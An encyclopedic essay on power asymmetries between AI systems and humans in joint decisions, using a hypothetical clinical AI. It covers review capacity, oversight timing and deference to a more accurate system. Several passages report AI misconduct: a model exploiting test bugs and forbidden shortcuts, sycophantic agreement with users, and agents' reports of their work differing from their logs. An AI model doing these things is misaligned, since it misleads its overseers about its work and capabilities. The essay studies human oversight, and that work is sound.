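# Power asymmetries between AI systems and humans in joint decision-making

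## What a joint decision is, and how the human and AI partners differ

A joint decision is one to which a person and an AI system both contribute judgments, regardless of who has the final say. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a detection program, or a programmer may approve changes that a coding system has written. A power asymmetry exists when one party can shape the outcome much more than the other. It may come from speed, knowledge, skill in argument, or the rules about who gets to decide, and these do not always favour the same side. The subject draws on philosophy, bargaining theory and experimental psychology. The main concern is that a person may formally have the final say over a faster and better-informed system but have no real chance to use it.

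### One patient, two recommendations

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Untreated clots in the lung can kill as many as 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is a blood thinner. But blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The evidence on treating clots this small is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

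The physician, Dr. Parker, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The hospital's AI system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. PE-TER is hypothetical. Real systems help diagnose such clots, but Pozzi and colleagues knew of none that recommends treatment. They stipulate that PE-TER has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as human clinicians.

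PE-TER and Dr. Parker work from different evidence. PE-TER compares the patient's data with the records and outcomes of similar patients. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard the patient's worries about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. Both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. A short course of the drug would be a compromise, which Dr. Parker might consider only because PE-TER's output made her think again.

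Two kinds of difference are already visible. A *speed asymmetry* is a difference in how fast the parties can form judgments, produce options and act. A *capability asymmetry* is a difference in knowledge, accuracy, memory or skill on the task at hand. Which party is more capable can depend on the task, since PE-TER can recall past patients much better than Dr. Parker but understand the current one less well.

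### Three ways to settle it

The case leaves out the rule for settling the disagreement. The usual rule in medicine is that the AI advises and the person decides. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 30% of physicians who use AI use it to create treatment plans and 17% use it to help with diagnosis. Even in diagnosis, the AI does not make the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

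PE-TER is an adviser with no vote, but it can still have plenty of power. Its output can determine which options Dr. Parker sees. If the screen offers a full dose, a short course and a clot-dissolving drug, she has to think of close monitoring on her own. The output can also persuade her through a confident tone or a well-chosen comparison with earlier patients. Even if it gives only a probability, somebody must set the threshold for treatment. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected ways of setting this threshold that left the doctor out. The patients preferred that doctors combine the AI's percentage with each patient's own values.

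A hospital could instead require both Dr. Parker and PE-TER to approve every order, giving each a veto. The value of a veto depends on what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the *disagreement point*. Here, a deadlock would leave the patient without blood thinners in the meantime, as Dr. Parker recommended. If the hospital's policy were to start every patient with a clot on a full dose until both parties agreed to stop, a deadlock would produce PE-TER's recommendation, even though neither party's knowledge or rights had changed.

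In the remaining arrangement, the AI acts and the person may stop it. PE-TER sends the order to the pharmacy, and Dr. Parker can cancel it until a nurse gives the dose. She formally has the final say, as she does when PE-TER only advises, but now she has to notice the order, form a view and object in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this difficulty in 1960.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, imagine a solar-powered rover called Co-OP that explores an unknown planet and keeps taking detours through the shade of a mountain. When the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, Co-OP warns that the sunlit route is not optimal, and they let it carry on out of curiosity. Months later they discover that the planet has unknown energy fields, and that the sunlit route would have drained the rover. Schmidt and Loidolt wrote the story so that the rover is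 right, but a rover with a faulty sensor could have looked exactly the same at the time. The scientists had the power to intervene, but this did not help them know which kind of rover they had.

These arrangements become less distinct in practice. A doctor with a full waiting room who approves each recommendation with one click is formally taking advice, but in effect the system acts unless she stops it.

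### Power, authority, influence and control

*Power* is the ability to shape what happens. *Authority* is a standing or a right, and a party can have either one without the other. A supplier that quietly changes PE-TER's default dose has power over treatment but no authority over it. Dr. Parker has that authority but cannot use it when the ordering software is down.

Authority over beliefs also differs from authority over actions. *Epistemic authority* is a standing to be believed on a subject. Pozzi and colleagues use the philosopher Arnon Keren's demanding account, on which an authority's word gives the listener a reason to set other evidence aside, not just more evidence to weigh. They doubt that either PE-TER or Dr. Parker should have that standing, since each has evidence the other lacks. *Practical authority* is a right to settle what will be done. Someone could be the best judge of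 lung clots and still have no right to decide anyone's treatment. Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that physicians have their freedom to decide for the sake of the patient's health, so it is not a personal possession. Philosophers have proposed tests for when anyone holds practical authority rightfully, and a good record of predictions is not obviously enough to pass them.

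Influence and control are both forms of power. A party has *influence* when it can shape another party's decision by supplying reasons, options or defaults, and *control* when it can settle the outcome without that decision. As an adviser, PE-TER has only influence. If Dr. Parker followed every recommendation, the patients would get the same treatments as they would under PE-TER's control, and the only difference would be that she could stop following the recommendations.

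Whether Dr. Parker could really stop following PE-TER depends on how she has been following it. *Deference* means adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, without settling the question oneself. Dr. Parker defers if she changes her mind because PE-TER is usually right, which may be sensible, but not if she changes it after studying PE-TER's comparison with earlier patients. Her disagreement is *meaningful* when she can form it in time, support it with reasons, and have it change the outcome when the reasons are good. A legal right to override PE-TER secures at most part of this, because it gives her no extra time or evidence.

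An obliging system can weaken disagreement too. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to please or agree with its user even when that makes it less accurate or candid. If PE-TER switched to close monitoring as soon as Dr. Parker objected, she would get her way without learning anything about whether she was right.

In political philosophy, *relational equality* is the ideal that people relate to one another as equals, with none ranked above another. *Domination* is exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, even if the other never uses it. A patient whose care depends on the goodwill of a kind doctor with unchecked power is dominated in this sense, even if the doctor never does anything the patient would mind.

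### Can an AI system be a partner?

One may question whether PE-TER can decide *with* anyone. Schmidt and Loidolt classify interactions with machines by whether the person and machine share a goal, and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine may do. A virus scanner that pauses when its user needs the computer's memory shares no goal with her. The two only coordinate, and the scanner is a partner in a trivial sense. A machine that works with a person towards a common goal set by people is a partner in a weak sense. Schmidt and Loidolt call this collaboration if people have programmed everything the machine can do, and cooperation if its behaviour goes beyond what people foresaw. A PE-TER that had learned its recommendations from patient records would fall under cooperation.

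They reserve partnership in the strong sense, the kind two people can have, for conscious beings. They argue that partners can betray each other because each expects the other not to treat them purely as a means. So a partner must be something that one could treat as an end in itself, and no one has yet explained how a machine could be that. They reject the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that what matters is how a robot appears to the person dealing with it, and hold that a feeling of partnership on one side is not enough to make a partnership.

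Even if they are right, very little about power changes, because their own definition of an agent doesn't mention consciousness. They count a machine as an agent once it is a "locus of control", meaning that the machine, and no longer a person, controls some part of the situation. An electric toy car with programmed steering qualifies. (The AI industry uses *agent* more narrowly, for an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools, with little or no instruction between steps.) If PE-TER's order reaches the pharmacy before Dr. Parker has seen it, she has lost control of the treatment, even if no conscious being has gained it. All the questions about her position therefore arise even if PE-TER is a partner only in the weak sense.

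Schmidt and Loidolt argue that because a machine has no goodwill to trust, people should judge it by measuring its reliability and keep trust for one another. They concede that this is hard where it is most needed, with systems whose behaviour people did not anticipate, because there may be no agreed criteria for measuring reliability.

### How large the differences are now

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had just released, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because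 the test contains few very long tasks, human completion times for those are often guesses, and the model was close to solving the whole set. By May 2026, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a rough comparison of speed, stating that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete.

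Other cautions apply to the horizon figures:

- Equal multiples are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Cheating distorts the score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts. They detected more of this than in any public model they had tested with the same set-up.
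- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Few joint decisions look like that.

Evidence from actual work shows a smaller and more uneven gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are a company's estimates about its own products. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such internal data from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and by a growing margin.

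AI models still trail people in judgment. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

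No single figure describes the capability gap between the AI system and its human partner. On well-specified, checkable work, the system may be far more capable and is certainly faster. Nobody has a comparable figure for Dr. Parker's decision, where people cannot agree on how to score the answer.

### What people still hold

Dr. Parker's first advantage is local knowledge. METR compares AI models with skilled people who, like new hires, lack the background that someone already on the project would have. Most real decisions involve such background, and the human usually knows more of it than the AI does. This advantage could shrink if hospitals gave PE-TER more kinds of evidence, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more sources the system draws on, the harder it is for Dr. Parker to see how much weight it gave each one.

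People also have a stake in the decision. The patient may bleed, and Dr. Parker will have to answer for what she did, to the patient and perhaps to a court. PE-TER can't suffer either consequence. Having a stake gives people a reason to be careful and a claim to be heard, though it doesn't make them right.

The humans also have legal standing. The patient can refuse the drug, and Dr. Parker decides whether to sign the order. The hospital can withdraw permission and stop using PE-TER altogether. That may be the strongest power on the list, but it weakens as the hospital comes to rely on the system. After five years of routine use, switching PE-TER off would probably slow the work and leave staff doing tasks they were out of practice at, which makes the threat to do so a weak one.

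### The system's power and the company's

A company chose PE-TER's training data, its threshold for treatment and the options on its screen, and can change them overnight for every hospital at once. If the company tuned PE-TER to favour an expensive drug, Dr. Parker would seem to be arguing with the system while a firm with a commercial interest was steering her. This control over how the system is built and changed is the *developer's power*. The *system's power* is the effect that its own outputs and actions have on a decision once it is running, through how fast it acts, how well it argues and what it does that no one instructed. GPT-5.6 Sol's forbidden shortcuts in METR's tests are an example of the system's power, since it is hard to see them as something OpenAI chose.

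Distinguishing the system's power from the company's matters because they need different remedies. A longer pause before PE-TER's orders take effect would restrain the system but leave the company's power unchanged. Competition law or an outside audit might limit the company without restraining the system.

Developers can limit what outside auditors see and publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary, and outside evaluators get access only at the companies' discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published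 about GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital deciding how far to rely on PE-TER could likewise see only the evidence that the company selling the system chose to share.

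## Whether a person can object in time

If PE-TER sends its own orders to the pharmacy, Dr. Parker can overrule it only until a nurse gives the dose. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes this problem in general terms. Wiener was responding to people who thought a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and who concluded that humans can always interfere with it.

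### Wiener's argument

A machine no more intelligent than its operator can still act too quickly for effective criticism. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but understanding takes time, and the machine may finish first. Criticism then comes too late to change what it did. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even though the car has no intelligence. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with what the machines can do.

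A working off switch does not solve this, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The failure takes months, but unsold bottles still pile up faster than the owner finds out about them. Whether a machine is too fast therefore always depends on the person overseeing it and the information that person has.

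The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its programmer is the source of any intentions it seems to have (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Even if Samuel was right, this does not weaken the argument about timing, because the car has no will either.

Samuel's reply is a stronger objection to another of Wiener's claims, that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener based this claim on slavery. Owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help and also obedient, and he supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. If Wiener meant that intelligent machines will want their own way, Samuel's objection applies. But the claim could also hold for a perfectly loyal slave. If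 his master relied on him to say what the letters meant and which offers were good, the master's orders already reflected the slave's judgment, and obeying them did little to limit the slave's influence. Even on this reading, the claim rests on an analogy, and it concerns capability more than speed, since a slow adviser could have the same influence.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent takes r consequential steps an hour and a person needs t minutes to judge each one. She can judge at most 60/t steps an hour, so the share she can judge is at most 60/(r × t), or all of them if that exceeds one. In an invented example with 120 steps an hour and 3 minutes per step, she can judge 20 steps an hour, or one in six, and the other 100 go ahead without her.

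*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same limit for institutions such as patent offices. Review is substantive only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, either some items get no review or every item gets less time than it needs. In the illustration, reviewing every step leaves 30 seconds for each. If one step in twenty contains an error, the agent makes six errors an hour, and careful review of a random sixth of the steps would catch about one of them. Spending 30 seconds on every step might catch more or fewer, but a reviewer who does this and finds little wrong cannot easily tell whether the agent is good or her review was shallow.

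Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites some evidence that hurried reviewers tend to approve. When a promotion cuts the time patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

If an agent does a step k times as fast as a person would, and checking the step takes her a fraction c of the time that doing it would, she can keep up with one agent as long as c × k is no more than 1. If the agent is five times as fast, checking must take at most a fifth as long as doing. That seems realistic for a program with good tests. It probably isn't realistic for Dr. Parker, because checking a recommendation properly means thinking through the case, which is most of the work.

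Hourly averages can also hide moments when no one would have time to object. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) puts the time for effective intervention in self-driving cars and industrial robots at a few seconds or even milliseconds. ARI, an advocacy group, proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, based partly on studies in which drivers taking back control from automated cars needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini see the same danger in military decision support, including nuclear early warning, where a person formally keeps authority over the use of force but may have little part in the decision because time is short.

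### Options, finished work and quick answers

Speed also gives the faster party control of the agenda. If PE-TER recommends a full dose while Dr. Parker is still reading the notes, the dose becomes the default and she has to argue for monitoring. The dose is also the default if the order has already gone out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Speed can similarly shift political power without a constitutional amendment. The theorist William Scheuerman, whom Susser (2022) discusses in *Decision Time*, argues that as events speed up, power drifts from slow, deliberative legislatures to the executive, which people associate with quick action.

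Finished work takes a lot of effort to reject. An agent may hand a programmer 3,000 lines of working code built on a design she would not have chosen. One sentence from her would have settled the design before the work began. Now she has to read the code, explain what is wrong with it and review the replacement. The agent can redo the code in minutes, so almost all the work of rejecting it falls on her. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, observes that AI output presented as finished leaves little "back-talk", the resistance in half-made work that invites people to change it. Naito counts writing a reasoned rejection as an additional load on the reviewer, separate from judging the item.

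A person who objects in time may still be unable to keep up with the system's replies. Suppose Dr. Parker objects that the patient's kidneys are weak, and two seconds later PE-TER responds with an adjusted dose and six studies that would take her an hour to read. She raises the history of bleeding and gets another answer just as fast. Each round takes her minutes but takes the system only seconds, so the exchange is likely to end when she runs out of time or patience. PE-TER's answers may be good, in which case she ought to give way. But she would stop objecting even if they weren't, so her silence is poor evidence that they persuaded her.

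### Making the machine wait

An obvious reply is that people choose how fast a machine may act. Susser argues that acceleration is not inevitable, and that waiting can improve a decision because some of the evidence does not exist yet. For example, later posts may show that an apparent death threat online was a friend's response to a surprise party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that an organisation set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

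The most obvious drawback of waiting for a person's judgment is lost speed. In the illustration, an agent that waits at every step does 20 steps an hour, a sixth of what it could do. Waiting can also do harm, as with the patient whose clot needs prompt treatment. And an organisation that slows down may lose to a faster one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that fear of what rivals are delegating to AI may do more than advances in the technology to push organisations to hand over decisions. More reviewers would help, but Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. That calculation applies where anyone can submit work, as at a patent office, and not to a hospital with a fixed staff and a caseload it controls.

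Designers have developed subtler ways of slowing things down, under the name of *friction*. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, use the word for intentional constraints that slow or challenge an interaction so that people deliberate. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes it as a break with the long-standing assumption that good design minimises effort and delay. Earlier researchers had argued that small obstacles, or "microboundaries", interrupt automatic behaviour. Several forms bear directly on the effects of speed:

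- The person records her own view before seeing the system's. This weakens the system's hold on the agenda, but she has to do much of the work that it was supposed to save.
- The system withholds its answer for some seconds, or until she asks for it.
- Two systems defend opposing options, so that she does not have to build the opposing case alone. She does have to read both.
- The system stops before a consequential step until she has verified it, and may show her alternatives. This catches work before it is finished, provided someone has identified the consequential steps correctly.

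La Rosa and Beretta warn that delays can be counterproductive when time is critical, and that too much friction frustrates people or becomes so familiar that they stop noticing it. Mitchell and colleagues, who favour friction, acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that very frequent approval requests can make the reviews worse. So a pause before every step is probably a bad use of friction, and designers have to decide where it is worth the annoyance. Whether delaying the AI's advice improves people's judgment is a question for experiments. A pause also gives people only time, which does not help if they lack the feedback they need to object, just as it would not help Wiener's ataxic patient to stand.

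### Judging afterwards

If an action is reversible, perhaps nobody needs to judge it first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this approach for computer security, where a defence may have to cut off a machine that is leaking data before there is time to consult a person. An accountable person authorises in advance a class of actions that the organisation can undo soon enough, and people audit those actions later. For any other action, the system either has to wait for approval or is made unable to take it.

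This works only if somebody finds the mistake while it is still easy to undo, and later review uses the same limited hours as earlier review. In the illustration, an eight-hour day leaves 800 steps unjudged, which would take another 40 hours to judge. Meanwhile, other steps build on the bad ones. Wiener's factory is a warning, since the owner could have stopped after any bottle.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. An intervention that comes too late therefore does not count as control. When nobody can reverse a decision, the paper argues, there is control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Dr. Parker can stop a blood thinner but cannot undo a haemorrhage it has already caused, so she has control over that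 harm only if she can act before the bleeding starts.

### Rules and plans in place of steps

People can also review whole plans instead of single steps. In the illustration, two plans an hour, each covering 60 steps and needing 15 minutes of thought, would take up half the reviewer's time and cover every step. Rules can work similarly. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges halt trading when prices cross a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight can take place when people design a system, while it runs or when they inspect it afterwards. Rules move much of this work to the design stage.

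Setting a stopping rule in advance requires foresight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes that a controller who cannot react in time has to predict, and that people may predict a complex, fast AI system badly. Anyone can measure the trigger for the exchange's rule, but a rule such as "Stop if the treatment no longer suits the patient" depends on somebody noticing that it applies. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes letting the agent ask for human input when it is uncertain, which is useful but leaves the agent to decide when the person gets a say.

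A plan is only a description of what an agent will do, yet Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Wiener advised that when people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. That advice is sound, but people who follow it must do in advance, with less information, the thinking they would otherwise have done along the way.

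### Speed on the person's side

An AI system's speed can also help the slower party. PE-TER could summarise the six studies for Dr. Parker, or prepare the best case for monitoring before she asks. In the illustration, summaries that cut the time per step from 3 minutes to 30 seconds would let the reviewer cover all 120 steps. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes something similar for investigators who search public sources for signs that an AI system has escaped control. AI would make the first pass, because people cannot read that much in time, and people would interpret what it finds. The proposal explicitly trades some depth for speed.

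Summaries also bring back the agenda problem, because the reviewer cannot object to what a summary omits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions, since the two can differ, but those checks also take time. Using a second AI system to check the first may help where the two have different weaknesses. Naito replies that someone must then verify the checker, and that a person who relies on an unverified checker to approve something is certifying what she has not reviewed. This seems too strong as a general objection, because testing a checker on a sample could take much less time than reviewing everything. But Dr. Parker's independence now depends on how well someone has tested the checker.

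### What argument can settle

Argument alone establishes that if consequential steps arrive faster than a person can judge them, and take effect before she can act, she will be unable to object to some of them in time, whatever her legal rights. This is true even if the machine is unintelligent or benevolent. The replies show that people can often avoid this situation, but each way of doing so sacrifices speed, safety while waiting or independence, or requires foresight.

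Argument alone cannot establish how often the condition holds. A mismatch in timing does not by itself show that control is getting worse, because the size of each change, the existing safety margins and the quality of the controls also matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI development, where new capabilities may arrive faster than people can assess them and respond. It also applies to an agent at work. If 110 of the agent's 120 steps are trivial and a reviewer can tell which, reviewing the other ten at 3 minutes each takes her only half the hour.

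The quantities to measure are how many steps matter, how long a competent person takes to judge one, how much worse her judgment gets under pressure, and how long a mistake stays reversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish two "clocks", the time they take to build a system and the time anyone takes to check it. A hospital could do the same for PE-TER by recording how long each order waits before it takes effect and how long doctors need to review one properly. The second number is harder to measure because doctors may spend far less time on a review than it needs.

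## Disagreeing with a more competent system

Even if Dr. Parker has all the time she needs to review PE-TER's recommendation, she still has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion when it differs from the system's. Philosophers who work on the *epistemology of disagreement* study what a person ought to believe after learning that someone else believes otherwise. Most of their work is about disagreements between equals, and only some of it helps a person facing a system that is right more often than she is.

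### Peers and superiors

In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Croce calls two people *epistemic peers* on a question when they have roughly equal access to the evidence and comparable intellectual resources. If one of them is clearly better placed, that person is the *epistemic superior*, and philosophers widely agree that the other should move towards the superior's view. For example, someone with recent memory loss should take her partner's word for where they spent last summer.

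Disagreement between peers is harder because neither has an obvious reason to give way. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and most of them do not carry over to superiors:

- On the Equal Weight View, each peer counts the other's opinion as much as her own. If one is 80% confident that they went to Italy and the other 40%, both should end up at 60%. With a superior, meeting halfway gives the weaker party far too much weight.
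- Steadfast views let each peer keep her belief. One defence is that if she has reasoned carefully, the likeliest explanation of the disagreement is that the other person slipped. This is much less plausible when the other party rarely slips.
- On the Right Reasons View, whoever judged the original evidence correctly should stand firm. This may be true of superiors too, but it is little use as advice, because Dr. Parker would already have to know who was right.
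- The Justificationist View allows standing firm only on beliefs with extremely strong support, such as 3 + 3 = 6. This does carry over. If PE-TER reports that the patient has no heartbeat while the patient is talking to her, Dr. Parker should conclude that PE-TER has failed.

Another defence of standing firm is that even peers have some private evidence, such as an intuition they cannot put into words. This argument is stronger when the other party is an AI system. Two doctors who have examined the same patient share most of their evidence, but Dr. Parker has seen and talked to the patient, while PE-TER has only the patient's data.

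Croce also describes a principle called Independence, under which a person in a disagreement should assess the other party's credentials on the question without relying on the reasoning behind their own answer. So Dr. Parker cannot call PE-TER unreliable just because it recommended a dose she thinks is wrong. She can point to its past failures if there is evidence other than her own opinion that they were failures.

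It may not be obvious which party is the superior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors such as evidence, background knowledge, time, distractions and bias, and one party will usually be ahead on some and behind on others. The entry therefore also defines a *likelihood superior* on a question as whoever is more likely to answer it correctly. This definition suits AI systems because it needs only a track record and does not depend on whether a machine can be intelligent or open-minded.

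### How often the weaker party is right

Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER as performing about as well as a clinician. Suppose instead that a person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a clot, correctly 70% of the time, and an AI system does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

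Suppose a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the person is right in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. They therefore disagree in 32% of cases, and the person is right in about 11% of those (0.035/0.32). If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person is right in only about 2% of disagreements (0.007/0.304).

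| AI's accuracy (person's is 70%) | How often they differ | Person is right when they differ | Both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 50% | 16% |
| 95% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| 99% | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, if the doctor has only the two answers to go on, her best policy is to follow the AI every time. Her answer is still useful as a check, because when it matches the AI's, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 2%. If she disagrees with the AI and a second doctor, also right 70% of the time and judging independently, agrees with her, the two doctors are right in only about 22% of such cases. Four doctors would have to agree with each other against the AI before their answer was more likely to be right.

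The result does not depend much on whether the two make their errors independently. If the AI's errors all fell on questions that the person gets right, she would be right in 14% of their disagreements. If they all fell on questions that she also gets wrong, she would never be right when they disagreed. Both would also be wrong in 6.7% of the cases where they agreed, above the AI's overall error rate of 5%, so agreement would be less reassuring than it looks. Shared errors are a realistic worry when developers train a system on doctors' own judgments.

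Whether she can tell which cases the AI gets wrong matters much more. Suppose one case in ten is of an unusual type, such as patients with a rare blood disorder, and the AI is right in only 60% of those. It can still be right in 95% of cases overall if it is right in almost 99% of the ordinary ones. The person is right 70% of the time in both groups. When the two disagree, she is right less than 3% of the time in ordinary cases but 61% of the time in unusual ones. If she can recognise the unusual cases and follows her own judgement only in those, the pair will be right in 96% of cases overall. This is only one more correct answer per hundred, but all the gain goes to the patients for whom the AI is least accurate. If she can't recognise the unusual cases, she can only go by her overall record, which is to be right in 11% of disagreements.

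Private information can have a larger effect. If Dr. Parker learns that the system analysed another patient's scan, its answer may be no better than chance for her patient. If so, she is right 70% of the time when she and the system disagree, despite the system's excellent record.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between likelihood peers and conditional peers. Someone may think a friend is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, which makes the friend her likelihood peer. But she may be so sure it is happening that, if the friend denied it, she would put the chance that the friend was mistaken at 95%. The friend is therefore not her *conditional peer*, which would require even odds once they disagree. Similarly, a person who is usually right 70% of the time may have evidence in a particular case that makes her 99% likely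 to be right. When she disagreed with the system that is right 95% of the time in such cases, she would be right about 84% of the time. This holds only if she is actually right 99 times in 100 when she feels that sure, and feeling sure is not good evidence of that.

### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

Suppose Dr. Parker accepts that the system is more reliable than she is. According to *preemptionism*, she should replace her own reasons with its output, as in Keren's account of epistemic authority. According to the *total evidence* view, she should consider the output along with her other reasons, possibly giving it great weight. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines both views as applied to AI and defends a version of the second.

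The argument for replacement is based on track records. A person who mixes her own judgment with a better one will sometimes override the better one, usually by mistake. In the 95% example, if she overrode the AI in a quarter of their disagreements and picked those cases no better than at random, she would be right about 89% of the time instead of 95%. Philosophers who defend preemptionism think she could avoid this loss by always following the AI.

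The strongest objection is that a more competent party can still miss something. A doctor who has discarded her own reasons cannot act on her knowledge that a patient belongs to a group the system handles badly. Lange argues that this danger is greater with AI than with a human expert. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken into account whatever they know, and the system doesn't show hesitation or doubt that might warn them. If the system gives only a verdict, the doctor also gives up her own reasons without getting any in return.

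A defender of replacement can answer that nobody is an authority on everything or forever. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, discusses a doctor whose advice has always been sound until she tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating her as an authority. Jäger also reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's proposal that laypeople can reject an authority's claim without expertise in its subject if other authorities disagree, if the authority has made a logical mistake, or if the claim implies something false in another field. Dr. Parker could use these checks against a system that reads scans far better than she does.

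Lange's own rule is to defer to a sufficiently reliable system by default. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

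The patient's bad experiences with blood thinners could meet the last condition if nobody entered them in the record. The history of bleeding probably would not, since PE-TER could read it in the record.

The most serious problem for the total evidence view is that people may weigh the evidence badly. Lange's fourth condition is especially easy to abuse. Nobody can see which factors an opaque system used, so almost any reason might be one it left out, and a doctor who wants to disagree will find one. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the system improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it.

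A person who disagrees with a more competent system can replace their own judgment with the system's or weigh the two. In ordinary cases, both approaches lead to the same action, because a judgment that is right 70% of the time, correctly weighed, never outweighs one that is right 95% of the time. They differ when the person has information the system lacks. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on how often this happens and how well people recognise it, which experiments can measure. If people recognise it poorly, replacement may be the better policy, even though weighing would be better if done well.

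Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard for deference, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close when developers have validated them thoroughly and clinicians can question odd results.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

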